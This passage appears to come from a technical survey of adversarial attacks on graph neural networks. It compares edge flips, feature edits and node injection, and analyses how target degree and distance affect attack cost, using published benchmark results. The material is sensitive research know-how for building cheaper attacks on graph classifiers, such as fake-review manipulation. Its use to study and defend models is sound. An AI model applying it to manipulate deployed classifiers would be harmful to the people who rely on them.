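This additivity holds only for the linear model with its edges and weights fixed. In a GCN with ReLU, one word can switch a hidden unit on or off, which changes the effect of another word. Feature changes and edge flips also interact, since $[\hat A^2]_{tu}$ scales the effect of a word in $u$ and any nearby flip can alter it.

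### Words, magnitudes and edges in one budget

An attacker can only add or remove an edge, but features take more than one form. In Cora and Citeseer, each feature records only whether a word occurs, and the L0 norm counts how many of these entries the attacker changed. PubMed's features are weighted word frequencies, and each paper in ogbn-arxiv has 128 numbers computed from its text. For numbers like these, researchers usually limit the size of the change, using either the L∞ norm (the largest change to any one entry) or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes). Changing all 500 features of a PubMed paper by 0.04 has an L2 norm of 0.89, almost the same as changing a single feature by 0.9. But the first change is 500 times larger than the second in the L0 norm and more than 20 times smaller in the L∞ norm.

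Zügner and colleagues put features and edges under one budget:

$$\sum_u\sum_i |X_{ui}-X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}| \le \Delta.$$

Changing one word uses as much of the budget as changing one edge. But an average Cora paper has about 19 words and four neighbours, so four changes can delete a fifth of its words or all of its links. If features are fractional and the budget adds up the sizes of the changes, 25 feature changes of 0.04 use as much of the budget as one edge change.

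Adding an edge also changes the target's representation far more than adding a word. For example, if a target has three neighbours, each of which also has three, a word in the target's own text has weight 0.25 under the linear model. If the attacker links the target to a paper with 19 words and one other link, each of those words gets weight 0.14. Their total weight is about 2.6, roughly ten times that of one word added to the target's text. Not all 19 words will favour the wrong class, but the attacker can choose among some 2,700 papers.

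Zügner and colleagues also limited which words Nettack may add, as a counterpart to the test on the degree distribution. Two words co-occur if some paper contains both. Let $S_u$ be the words originally in paper $u$, let $d_j$ be the number of words that co-occur with word $j$, and let $E_{ij}=1$ if $i$ and $j$ co-occur. Nettack may add word $i$ only if

$$\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} \;>\; \frac12\cdot\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{1}{d_j}.$$

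The left side is the probability of landing on $i$ after one random step along the co-occurrence links from a randomly chosen word in the paper. Suppose a paper contains two words, "Bayesian", which co-occurs with 100 words, and "method", which co-occurs with 1,000. The threshold is then 0.00275. A new word that co-occurs only with "Bayesian" scores 0.005 and passes, while one that co-occurs only with "method" scores 0.0005 and fails, so co-occurring with a common word adds little to the score. In papers on neural networks, the words Nettack changed most often included "probabilistic" and "bayesian" when this rule applied, but without it they included "david", which had never appeared in that class. Removing words is always allowed, since it creates no new combinations.

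### What the experiments found

Zügner and colleagues ran Nettack on Cora with edge flips only, with feature changes only, and with both. At equal budgets, edge flips raised the attacker's loss more than feature changes did. The combined attack was strongest and needed about three changes to misclassify a target. Since Nettack takes the best available change at each step, changing a word feature must sometimes have raised the loss more than any remaining edge flip. The comparison used the linear surrogate with fixed weights, where both kinds of change are easiest to score, and the budget counted a word change the same as an edge flip. It doesn't establish how the two compare on a retrained GCN.

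Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, compared edge and feature changes on a trained two-layer GCN, using evasion attacks with access to the model's gradients. In their feature attack, one node changes its own features to make the model misclassify another node, the victim. If the features are binary, the attacker flips the entry with the largest gradient, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the prediction changes or the attacker reaches the limit. In their edge attack, the attacker adds or removes a single edge.

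Besides the citation graphs, Finkelshtein and colleagues used a Twitter network with 95,415 users, where the task is to identify hateful ones. Its original features were averages of word vectors, and editing an average directly may produce numbers that no actual post would give. They therefore rebuilt the features from the 10,000 most frequent words in the original text. For PubMed and Twitter they limited both the size of each change and the number of features changed, because a post that uses a large part of the vocabulary at low frequency would be easy to spot.

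The limits allowed changes to 14 words on Cora, 37 on Citeseer, 25 on PubMed and 1,000 on Twitter. Each limit was meant to stay below the number of words in an average node, but the Citeseer and Twitter limits are above it. The table gives the GCN's percentage accuracy on test nodes.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 89.1 |
| Features of a random node near the victim | 71.5 | 47.7 | 74.3 | 85.5 |
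| One edge of a random node near the victim | 70.5 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 82.7 |
| Features of a node chosen by gradient | 64.4 | 37.5 | 68.5 | 53.9 |
| Features of the victim itself | 53.4 | 23.4 | 46.3 | 80.1 |
| One edge chosen by gradient from the whole graph | 29.7 | 11.9 | 15.3 | 82.0 |

When the attacker controls a random node, the edge and feature attacks are about equally strong on Cora and Citeseer. The edge attack is stronger on PubMed, where it lowers accuracy to 59.7% (65.1% in the paper's appendix), compared with 74.3% for the feature attack. Lowering PubMed accuracy to 59.7% with the feature attack required changing the features of five random nodes together.

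When the attacker can choose which edge or node to change, changing an edge does far more damage than changing a node's features on the three citation graphs. The comparison is slightly uneven because the attacker may choose one of the victim's own edges but never the victim's own features. The row for the victim's own features is a fairer comparison, and the edge still does more damage there. On a GCN, changing one well-chosen edge did more damage than changing 14 of the victim's own words on Cora or 37 on Citeseer, so a shared budget that counts an edge change and a feature change equally seems badly calibrated.

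On Twitter the order reverses. Users there have about 46 links on average, so one more link changes little. A node with few links can still strongly influence a well-connected neighbour. If the victim has 45 links and a neighbour is linked only to the victim, a GCN layer gives the neighbour's features a weight of 0.10 and the victim's own only 0.02. This probably explains why changing a chosen node's features worked so much better than changing the victim's. The Twitter result is also the noisiest in the table, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points over five runs.

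Ngo and colleagues found almost no difference between attacks that change edges and attacks that change features. Their 2026 benchmark also included feature versions of five edge attacks, run against ordinary models on the three citation graphs. On Cora with a budget of one, Nettack made a GCN misclassify 29.3% of targets by changing features and 29.6% by changing edges. Across the 15 combinations of graph and budget for evasion attacks on a GCN, the misclassification rates for the two versions of Nettack differed by at most 4.3 percentage points.

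This table is hard to interpret. If one unit of budget covered one word change, changing a word would be as harmful as changing an edge, which doesn't fit the 2018 comparison or the results of Finkelshtein and colleagues. It is unclear from the description of the feature versions what one unit of budget covers, or whether the attacks could still flip edges. If they could, I would expect near-identical results. I would not treat the table as evidence that changing features is as harmful as changing edges.

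### Replacing an edge with a new node

An attacker can also add new nodes with features they choose, without changing the existing nodes or edges. Chen, Yang and colleagues proved in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) that, under certain assumptions, such a node can reproduce the effect of an added edge.

Suppose an edge attacker would link the target $t$ to a node $v$. The injecting attacker instead creates a node $w$ and links it to both. Either way, the target gains one neighbour, so the weights on its old neighbours shrink by the same amount. With one layer, the only remaining difference is the new term in the target's sum:

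$$\underbrace{\frac{X_v}{\sqrt{(\tilde d_t+1)(\tilde d_v+1)}}}_{\text{edge to } v}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{X_w}{\sqrt{3\,(\tilde d_t+1)}}}_{\text{injected node}}.$$

The 3 counts the two links of $w$ and its self-loop. The terms are equal if

$$X_w=\sqrt{\frac{3}{\tilde d_v+1}}\;X_v.$$

If $v$ has at least one neighbour, then $\tilde d_v\ge 2$ and the factor is at most 1, so $X_w$ is a copy of $v$'s features, either unchanged or scaled down. If $v$ has five neighbours, the factor is 0.65.

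With two layers, $w$ must also supply what $v$'s neighbours would have sent through $v$, so $X_w$ becomes a mixture of the features of $v$, its neighbours and the target. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to any number of layers by induction. Once $w$ reproduces the edge's effect, the attacker can adjust $X_w$ further to do more damage, so the best injection attack is at least as harmful as the best edge attack with the same budget.

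The proof assumes a linear model with fixed weights, a graph without isolated nodes, and no defence. It also requires continuous features that the attacker can rescale. Cora's features are binary, recording only whether each word is present, so they can't take a value such as 0.65. In the two-layer case the mixture usually includes a negative multiple of the target's features, which is possible for features standardised around zero but not for word counts. The argument is looser for deleted edges because it relies on an analogy between removing a supportive neighbour and adding a hostile one, both of which raise the other classes' probabilities.

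The budgets are not directly comparable either. Chen and colleagues count an injected node as one unit, even though it adds two edges and a full set of features. In a simpler injection, Finkelshtein and colleagues attached one new node to the victim by a single edge and optimised its features. Accuracy on PubMed fell to 10.1%, compared with 15.3% for the best single flip between existing nodes. Unlike the flip, the injected node is not limited to features that some paper already has.

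That freedom becomes a weakness if the model discards links between dissimilar nodes. For a simplified graph in which a node's features depend only on its class, Chen and colleagues prove that further optimisation never makes the injected node more similar to the target. If a defence removes links between sufficiently dissimilar nodes, the injection attack is then no more harmful than the edge attack it imitates.

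### When edges are the more dangerous channel

Edges have a large advantage in the table above, which is for a GCN, but this doesn't carry over to every model. Finkelshtein and colleagues repeated the experiments on three other architectures. GIN adds up the neighbours' features without normalising by degree, GraphSAGE handles a node's own features separately from its neighbours', and GAT is a graph attention network. Each cell gives accuracy after the feature attack, then after the edge attack. Both attacks use the gradient to choose the node or edge.

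| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 64.4 / 29.7 | 37.5 / 11.9 | 68.5 / 15.3 |
| GIN | 26.8 / 10.7 | 8.8 / 4.8 | 24.9 / 10.3 |
| GraphSAGE | 56.2 / 48.9 | 28.1 / 40.4 | 46.5 / 64.7 |
| GAT | 58.2 / 67.8 | 37.0 / 48.3 | 52.0 / 63.5 |

Feature changes did more damage to GAT on all three graphs, and to GraphSAGE on two. This may be partly because the attack searched poorly for edges. On PubMed, choosing an edge from the whole graph left GraphSAGE with 64.7% accuracy, while choosing only among the edges of a random node left it with 64.2%. The whole graph includes those edges, so an exact search over it would have done at least as well. GraphSAGE seems somewhat harder to attack through edges, since Ngo and colleagues found it the most resistant of four ordinary models. But we can't tell from these figures whether the model resists edge flips or the gradient ranks them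 badly.

Whether changing edges or features does more damage depends as much on the limit on feature changes as on the model. If the limit caps only the size of each change, an attacker can shift every feature slightly, and the total effect grows with the number of features, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued for pixels. An attacker can't do this with edges, because the smallest possible change is a whole edge. With a loose enough cap, changing features would do more damage than changing edges on a GCN too. The PolBlogs dataset has no features, so an attacker can only change edges.

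The choice between changing edges and changing features can also depend on the attacker's access. The edge attack gets its largest gains by choosing any pair of nodes in the graph. An outsider who controls one account usually can't do that, but can still edit their own posts. In the results for a random attacker node, the closest to this situation, flipping a single edge had no clear advantage over changing a few words on Cora or Citeseer.

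## Degree of the target and of the added neighbours

A node with two neighbours is usually easier to attack than a node with fifty, because adding or deleting one edge changes a larger share of what the model averages. Published measurements of the protection a high degree gives range from almost none to nearly complete, mostly because studies set the budget differently.

### A vote among neighbours

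A simplified model, which leaves out most of what a GCN computes, illustrates where the protection comes from. Suppose there are two classes, and the prediction for a node is the sign of an average over the node and its neighbours. Each contributes +1 if it supports the node's correct class and −1 if it doesn't, and the node itself supports its correct class. With $p$ agreeing and $q$ disagreeing neighbours, the sum is $1+p-q$. The average has the same sign as the sum, so the attacker only has to make the sum negative.

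Adding a disagreeing neighbour lowers the total by 1, and so does deleting an agreeing one. After $k$ flips the total is $1+p-q-k$, which first becomes negative at

$$k = p - q + 2.$$

A node with four agreeing neighbours and one disagreeing neighbour therefore takes five flips. If a share $h$ of the node's $d$ neighbours agree, then $p-q=(2h-1)d$, and the attack needs $(2h-1)d+2$ flips. With $h=0.8$, a node with 5 neighbours takes 5 flips and a node with 50 takes 32. With $h=0.5$, a node takes two flips whatever its degree, so additional neighbours make a node harder to attack only if they mostly agree.

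Squirrel, a heterophilous network of Wikipedia pages with about 80 links per page, gives some support for this. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, the strongest attack made a GCN misclassify 70% of its targets there with only one edge flip each. The evidence is limited because a GCN can learn patterns other than a majority vote, but the high average degree did not protect those pages.

### The weight of an added neighbour

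On homophilous graphs, the vote formula overestimates how many edge flips an attack needs. The average paper in Cora has four neighbours, so the formula gives six flips if all four agree and four flips if one disagrees. MiBTack, the minimum-budget attack, needed only 1.3 flips per target on a GCN. A GCN weights neighbours unequally, and the attacker can look for neighbours with more weight.

In Nettack's linear model, the weight of a node $w$ in the prediction for a target $v$ is $[\hat A^2]_{vw}$. If the attacker links $v$ to $w$ and they share no neighbours, the formula given earlier for this entry reduces to

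$$[\hat A^2]_{vw}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\,\tilde d_w}}\left(\frac{1}{\tilde d_v}+\frac{1}{\tilde d_w}\right),$$

where $\tilde d_v$ and $\tilde d_w$ count the self-loop and the new edge. The weight falls quickly as the degree of $w$ rises:

| $\tilde d_w$ | Weight if $\tilde d_v=4$ | Weight if $\tilde d_v=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.011 |
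| 20 | 0.03 | 0.005 |

An added neighbour $w$ has $\tilde d_w=2$ only if it had no links before the attack, so the lowest possible value in a graph without isolated nodes is 3. An existing neighbour with four links has $\tilde d=5$. For a target with $\tilde d_v=4$, a previously unlinked paper gets 2.6 times the weight of this existing neighbour, and a hub (a node with many links) with $\tilde d_w=20$ gets a third of the existing neighbour's weight.

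This doesn't make a link to a hub eight times less harmful than a link to an unlinked paper, because the hub also passes on its neighbours' features. If each of those neighbours has four links, an edge to the hub brings in a total weight of about 0.25, compared with 0.39 for an edge to the unlinked paper. The hub's total is spread over 20 nodes, some of which may support the target's class. Two thirds of the unlinked paper's total falls on its own words, and the rest returns to the target. An attacker who has found an unlinked paper with very hostile words therefore gains much more by linking to it than by linking to the hub.

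Suppose a target has nine neighbours with four links each, and that the target, its neighbours and their other neighbours all have a score of +1. The voting formula gives 11 flips. In the linear GCN, an attacker who only adds edges needs:

| New neighbours | Score of each | Edges needed |
|---|---|---|
| Previously unlinked papers | −3 | 4 |
| Previously unlinked papers | −1 | 14 |
| Hubs with 18 other neighbours | −3 | 14 |

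The last row assumes that 14 of each hub's other neighbours have a score of −1 and four have a score of +1. The attacker needs to change fewer edges than half the number of neighbours only when it finds papers with both few links and extreme scores. Otherwise the attack takes more edge changes than in the vote, because the target's two-step neighbours also support it.

Ngo and colleagues designed L¹D-RND as a deliberately naive baseline that uses no gradients and no surrogate model. At each step it randomly adds or deletes an edge. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the one with the highest degree, on the reasoning that a hub gathers the most messages. To delete one, it disconnects the target from a neighbour that, together with its own neighbours, has large feature values.

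With one flip on Cora, L¹D-RND made a GCN misclassify 13% of targets, compared with 26% to 32% for six published attacks. In a poisoning test, it did about the same as random flips (15.5% against 15.3%), but with five flips it did better (34.7% against 30.8%). These results roughly match the calculation above, because low-degree papers have little advantage over hubs when the attacker doesn't know their scores.

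Linking to hubs seems more useful against other models. With five flips against PNA, a network that combines several ways of aggregating messages, L¹D-RND reached 57% and random flips 46%. Some of that gain comes from the deletions, so it doesn't measure the effect of linking to hubs alone.

### Budgets that grow with degree

Zügner and colleagues had noticed that high-degree nodes were harder to attack, so they set Nettack's budget at the target's degree plus two. The table shows the share of targets that the model classified correctly before and after the attack.

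| Degree of target | Budget | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3–7 | 87.8% | 0.3% |
| 6–10 | 8–12 | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| 11–20 | 13–22 | 100% | 1.4% |
| 21–100 | 23–102 | 100% | 3.6% |
| over 100 | over 102 | 100% | 5.0% |

Degree appears to give almost no protection, but this is mostly because the budget grows with degree. In the vote, changing the prediction for a node with $d$ neighbours takes at most $d+2$ flips, with the most needed when all the neighbours agree, so a budget of $d+2$ always lets the attacker win. This budget also allows more flips per neighbour at low degree, with three for a degree-1 node but only about one for a degree-100 node. That may explain why accuracy after the attack rises slightly with degree.

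Zhang and colleagues ran MiBTack as a white-box evasion attack on Cora and Citeseer and plotted the number of edge flips it needed against the target's degree. The straight line they fitted slopes upward, so nodes with more neighbours tended to need more flips. But many nodes lay below the line, and for these the attack needed fewer flips than half their degree.

The averages for whole graphs follow the same pattern. MiBTack's figures for PolBlogs (about eight flips for 27 neighbours) and Cora (1.3 flips for four) both come to about 0.3 flips per neighbour. The two graphs differ in their number of classes and in whether nodes have features, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

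### A fixed budget and a different set of targets

In a large benchmark meant to compare earlier attacks on equal terms, Ngo and colleagues gave the attacker between one and five flips per target, regardless of the target's degree. The seven attacks were Nettack, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA, L¹D-RND, FGA and GOttack. FGA is a greedy gradient attack, and GOttack searches only among nodes that occupy certain positions in the graph's local structure.

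The benchmark covered six datasets: Cora, Citeseer, PubMed, ogbn-arxiv, and the heterophilous Wikipedia networks Squirrel and Chameleon. On ogbn-arxiv, only three attacks and two victim models finished within 120 hours. On the other graphs, the victim models were a GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE, PNA and nine models with defences, though not every model ran on every graph. The attacker did not know the victim's architecture and, in the main tests, used a fixed surrogate model to choose which edges to flip. Each attack had an evasion version and a poisoning version.

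Ngo and colleagues tuned the victim models, as anyone deploying a model would, whereas earlier attack papers often used fixed settings. For each of five random splits of the data, they tried every combination of settings in a grid (2,187 for the GCN) and kept the one with the best validation accuracy on the unchanged graph. They tuned the surrogates in the same way. Of the study's 453,461 training runs, 354,501 were for tuning and 98,960 for testing the attacks. Leaving out the tuning changed the misclassification rates by 5 percentage points on average and by up to 19 points.

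Every run attacked 50 nodes that the victim had classified correctly:

- the 10 with the highest degree
- the 10 with the lowest degree
- the 10 with the largest margin
- the 10 with the smallest margin
- 10 chosen at random

With three runs on each of the five splits, a typical figure in the benchmark summarises 750 attacks.

On the three citation graphs, the attacks made undefended models misclassify only 5% to 28% of the highest-degree targets, even after retraining. The next table gives misclassification rates by exact degree for Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD, averaged over the four undefended models in the evasion setting.

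| Degree of target | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 7 | 50% | 31% |
| 9 | 29% | 12% |
| 12 | 47% | 19% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

The decline is uneven at the higher degrees. The standard deviations on Cora exceed 40 percentage points at some of them, so the rise at degree 12 is probably noise. The decline over the first nine degrees is clear on both graphs.

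These results are compatible with the Nettack table. At 0.3 flips per neighbour, a paper with 5 neighbours takes two flips and a paper with 50 takes 15. A budget of five is enough for the first but not the second, while a budget of degree plus two allows 52 flips for the second, more than three times what it needs. A high degree raises the number of edges an attacker must change, but it doesn't much raise the share of the target's edges that must change. The cost to a seller who pays for each fake review depends on the number, so a product with hundreds of honest reviews is considerably safer than the Nettack table suggests.

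### Do the usual targets overstate attacks?

Zügner and colleagues evaluated Nettack on 40 target nodes per split: the 10 with the largest margin, the 10 with the smallest margin and 20 chosen at random. Later evaluations, including those of PR-BCD and GOttack, chose targets in nearly the same way. Ngo and colleagues object that this selection leaves out most high-degree nodes, so the reported success rates make attacks look stronger and models look more fragile than they are.

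Including degree as a criterion for choosing targets lowered the misclassification rate by 9.8 percentage points on average. The drop was about 7 points on Cora, 7.5 on Citeseer and 15 on PubMed, and it reached 26 points for PR-BCD with three flips against a GCN on PubMed. Rates fell even though the targets chosen this way also include the 10 nodes with the lowest degree, which are easy to attack.

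The objection is right about hubs, since earlier studies had tested few of them and the small citation graphs that most attacks can handle don't contain many. It is weaker for the average node, because a random sample of Cora contains few hubs only because the graph itself does. The average over the benchmark's 50 targets doesn't describe a typical paper either, since the 10 highest-degree papers are a fifth of the targets but 0.4% of the graph. Rates broken down by degree avoid the problem because readers can weight them to match the network they care about.

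Ngo and colleagues also point out that many real networks have much higher average degrees than these benchmarks. If neighbours in those networks mostly agree, a few edge flips should do less damage there than on Cora. The Squirrel result suggests this may not hold for every dense network.

### Degree and margin

Hubs could resist attacks because they have many neighbours or because the model is highly confident about them, and the two tend to occur together. In the Nettack experiments, the model correctly classified every target with more than 10 neighbours before the attack, compared with 82% to 88% of those with fewer.

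Part of the link comes from how a GCN normalises. The weights a layer gives to a node and its neighbours don't add up to 1. If each neighbour has four edges, the weights add up to 0.92 for a node with 3 neighbours and to 4.4 for a node with 99. When the neighbours agree, the node with 99 neighbours therefore has scores several times larger, and the softmax turns the larger gap between scores into a higher probability for the leading class.

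Degree and margin still affect the attacker differently. The margin measures how far the prediction has to move, and the degree affects how far one flip can move it. The vote makes it possible to vary them separately, using the average vote as the margin:

| Neighbours | Agreeing | Disagreeing | Average vote | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 19 | 15 | 4 | 0.6 | 13 |
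| 19 | 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 3 |

At the same margin of 0.6, the node with 19 neighbours takes more than three times as many flips as the node with 4. But a node whose 19 neighbours are almost evenly split takes fewer flips than the node with 4. Zhang and colleagues did not check this, but such nodes could account for some of the cases below the line in their plots.

To compare the number of flips with the model's confidence, they sorted the targets by how many flips each one took and divided them into ten equal groups. Accuracy and average confidence both rose from the most fragile group to the most robust, but confidence was higher than accuracy in the fragile groups and lower in the robust ones. Anyone who relied on the model's confidence would therefore put too much trust in its predictions for the nodes that are easiest to attack.

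The benchmark doesn't show how much of the protection is due to degree alone. It tests the highest-degree nodes and the largest-margin nodes as separate groups, but the highest-degree nodes may also have large margins. Comparing nodes with equal margins but different degrees would separate the two effects.

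## Distance from the target

An attacker who can't change the target's own edges can still add or remove edges near it. These changes do much less damage, and in most graph neural networks a change more than a few steps away has no effect on the target.

### How far a flip can reach

Each layer moves information one step, so in a network with $L$ layers, a graph edge can carry a message to the target only if one of its ends is within $L-1$ steps of the target. In a two-layer GCN, the edge has to touch the target or one of its neighbours.

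One small exception is that in a GCN, the weight on a node at the rim of the receptive field depends on that node's own degree. Suppose a paper $w$ is two steps from the target and all the degrees involved, counting self-loops, are 4, so that $w$ has weight 1/16. If the attacker links $w$ to a paper outside the receptive field, that paper's words don't reach the target, but the degree of $w$ rises to 5 and its weight falls from 0.063 to 0.056. This doesn't happen in a model that takes a plain average over neighbours, without dividing by the neighbours' degrees.

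The limit doesn't hold for poisoning attacks, in which a flip near any labelled paper can alter the weights and with them every prediction.

### One step or two

The linear model behind Nettack allows an exact comparison between a direct attack, on the target's own edges, and an influence attack, on edges of other nodes. Suppose the attacker adds an edge from a new node $w$ either to the target $t$ or to the target's neighbour $u$, and that $t$, $u$ and $w$ all have degree 4 after the change. If no other short path joins $w$ to the target, its weight in the target's prediction is

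$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\cdot 4}}\left(\frac14+\frac14\right)=\frac18}_{\text{attached to the target}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\cdot 4}}\cdot\frac14=\frac1{16}}_{\text{attached to a neighbour}}.$$

The direct weight is double because a message from an adjacent node can use a self-loop at either end.

An indirect link loses more than half the influence of a direct one, because a direct link also brings the neighbours of $w$ within two steps of the target. If every node has degree $D$, counting self-loops, then a direct link gives $w$ weight $2/D^2$ and each of its $D-2$ other neighbours weight $1/D^2$, for a total of $1/D$. An indirect link brings in only $w$, with weight $1/D^2$. In a homophilous graph the neighbours of a hostile paper are mostly hostile too, so a direct link can do about $D$ times as much damage as an indirect one.

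A third layer extends the attacker's reach by one step, but distant nodes still have little influence on the target. With $D=4$ and no short cycles in the graph, a three-layer linear model gives a node a weight of 1/8 at one step from the target, 3/64 at two steps and 1/64 at three.

### Measured gaps between direct and influence attacks

Zügner and colleagues made the first measurements in 2018. They ran Nettack as a direct attack and as an influence attack through five randomly chosen neighbours of the target, with a budget of the target's degree plus two. Edge flips and word changes shared this budget, so the influence attack could also edit the neighbours' text. In *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with edge flips only, a budget equal to the target's degree, and all the target's neighbours as attacker nodes. They used their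 own method, the Simplified Gradient-based Attack (SGA), on 1,000 random test nodes per graph. The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN classified correctly after retraining.

| Attack | Graph | No attack | Direct | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | Cora-ML | 90 | 1 | 67 |
| Nettack | Citeseer | 88 | 2 | 62 |
| Nettack | PolBlogs | 93 | 6 | 86 |
| SGA | Cora | 83.5 | 2.1 | 56.2 |
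| SGA | Citeseer | 71.6 | 3.8 | 38.5 |
| SGA | PubMed | 86.5 | 2.0 | 70.7 |
| SGA | Reddit | 93.6 | 5.4 | 83.6 |

Influence attacks were weakest on PolBlogs and Reddit, which have about 27 and 100 links per node. The factor $D$ would predict this, but in Nettack's test on PolBlogs the five attacker nodes were also a small share of a typical blog's neighbours, which could also explain the weak result there.

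Direct attacks that used class labels but otherwise chose edges at random did about as well as optimized influence attacks. On Cora-ML, linking the target to random papers of other classes left 61% of targets correctly classified, compared with 67% for Nettack's influence attack. In tests by Li and colleagues on Cora, a direct attack that made random flips using the true labels left 60.2% correct, compared with 56.2% for SGA through the neighbours. Random flips at the neighbours had almost no effect (83.0%).

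The influence attack's advantage is that it is less noticeable. Li and colleagues measured how much an attack changes the graph's degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree. On Citeseer, SGA changed it by 3.4% as a direct attack and by 1.7% as an influence attack.

Vulnerability varies by architecture. SGA's influence attack lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy on PubMed only from 86.1% to 82.6%. Li and colleagues attribute this resistance to GraphSAGE's separate handling of a node's own features, which an edge attack does not change.

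#### Feature changes lose less with distance

Recent work on indirect attacks has focused on features. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) tests an attack on Cora that changes up to five words per target, either in the target's own text or in its neighbours' text. The attack succeeded on 23.0% of targets when it changed their own text and 19.0% when it changed their neighbours' text, a far smaller gap than for edge attacks. With one word, the success rates were 13.0% and 9.5%.

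The linear model provides a possible explanation. If every node has degree 4, a word in the target's own text has weight 1/4 and a word in a neighbour's text has weight 1/8. But a direct attacker can add the most damaging word only once and must then use the second best, while an influence attacker can add the best word to several neighbours. Words in some neighbours also have more weight. If a neighbour's only link is to the target, its words have weight 0.27, compared with 0.31 for the target's own.

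Finkelshtein and colleagues tested this without gradients by having the attacker take over the victim's neighbour with the fewest links and change its words. This left a GCN with 61.2% accuracy on Cora, which was more damage than choosing the attacker node by gradient caused, but less than changing the victim's own words. Distance still mattered a great deal. When the attacker was a random node at least two steps from the victim, accuracy was 76.5%, not far below the 80.5% without an attack.

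Takahashi (2020), in *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*, reports the more alarming result that an attacker can fool a classifier with high confidence by poisoning one node two or more steps away. The two results are compatible because Takahashi's concerns what is possible for some targets, while the other is an average over random pairs.

*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) considers only first-order neighbours, on the ground that influence fades with distance, whereas *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) attacks the target sensor only indirectly, by changing the features of a limited number of other sensors.

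### How much of the graph the attacker must see

Zügner and colleagues also limited Nettack to a subgraph, built by adding nodes in order of their distance from the target until it covered a chosen share of the graph. Nettack trained its surrogate and chose its changes using only this subgraph. The researchers then applied the changes to the full graph and trained a GCN on it. The direct attack still did serious damage when Nettack saw 10% of the graph. The influence attack needed to see about 75% and make more changes.

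Ten percent of Cora-ML is 281 papers, which is far more than the receptive field of most targets, so the influence attack probably had enough information about the target's surroundings. A larger subgraph provides a better-trained surrogate and more papers far from the target to link to, and in a homophilous graph those are the most likely to belong to other classes. A direct attacker can manage with worse candidates because each link affects the target more.

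In *Blackknife*, the 2026 attack on graphs with several node types, the attacker sees still less of the graph. It sees the target, its immediate neighbours and the edges between them, but none of the neighbours' other edges. It also knows the target's true label and the features of the nodes it might link to. It flips only edges at the target, so this one-step view is enough to know which of those edges already exist.

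### Searching only near the target

Locality also reduces the computation an attack needs, since most of the graph is irrelevant to any one prediction. SGA, for example, trains the same kind of linear model as Nettack, then extracts the subgraph within two steps of the target. The subgraph gives exactly the same prediction for the target as the full graph, as long as the attacker normalises with the full graph's degrees.

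The subgraph alone would allow only deletions and links between papers that are already close, so SGA adds some outside nodes. It finds the target's second most likely class, takes the nodes of that class as candidates (about 355 papers if Cora's seven classes were equal in size), and keeps those with the largest gradients, up to the budget. It then flips one edge at a time. After an insertion, the new neighbour's neighbours may lie within two steps of the target, so SGA adds them to the subgraph before computing the next gradient. It also divides the surrogate's scores by 5 before the softmax, because the surrogate is often so confident that the gradients almost vanish.

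On PubMed, SGA took 0.02 seconds per target. Nettack took 40 seconds for a direct attack and 121 for an influence attack, which has more attacker nodes to consider. SGA took 12 to 15 seconds per target on Reddit, which has 233,000 nodes and 11.7 million edges, while Nettack failed there.

Restricting the search to a subgraph seems to make SGA less effective. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, a GCN on Citeseer misclassified 23.5% of targets after one flip chosen by SGA, compared with 28.1% for Nettack and 34.5% for PR-BCD. Geisler and colleagues suspect that the subgraph is the cause, since PR-BCD may add edges anywhere. Another reason may be that the subgraph leaves out a candidate's neighbours until the attacker adds the link, so SGA ranks candidates by their own words, although the neighbours can contribute as much weight or more.

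The surrogate seems to matter more than either. On ogbn-arxiv, with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, SGA trailed PR-BCD by 34 percentage points when attacking a GCN, but by only 8 (83% versus 91%) when attacking the same kind of linear model as its surrogate.

Subgraphs also become large when the graph is dense or the network is deep. On Products, which has 2.4 million nodes, Geisler and colleagues found that SGA sometimes needed more than 11 GB of memory for three message-passing steps and typically more than 32 GB for four.

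#### The PageRank version of PR-BCD

PPRGo, the model that Geisler and colleagues attacked on the 111 million nodes of Papers100M, takes the weights for its single averaging step from the personalised PageRank matrix

$$\Pi=\alpha\big(I-(1-\alpha)D^{-1}A\big)^{-1}.$$

Here $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees, $\alpha$ is the probability that the random walk stops at each step, and row $t$ of $\Pi$ holds the target's weights.

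Changing only the edges into the target alters only row $t$ of $D^{-1}A$. Let $r$ be $(1-\alpha)$ times the new row minus the old one. The update formula mentioned earlier, the Sherman–Morrison formula, then gives the target's new weights:

$$\Pi_t^{\text{new}}=\Pi_t+\frac{\Pi_{tt}\;r\Pi}{\alpha-(r\Pi)_t}.$$

The product $r\Pi$ combines only the rows of the target's current and potential neighbours. PR-BCD's block holds $b$ candidates, and PPRGo keeps only the $k$ largest entries of each row, so memory grows with $bk$ and doesn't depend on the size of the graph. The formula also works for fractional edges, so the attacker can take gradients through it without a surrogate.

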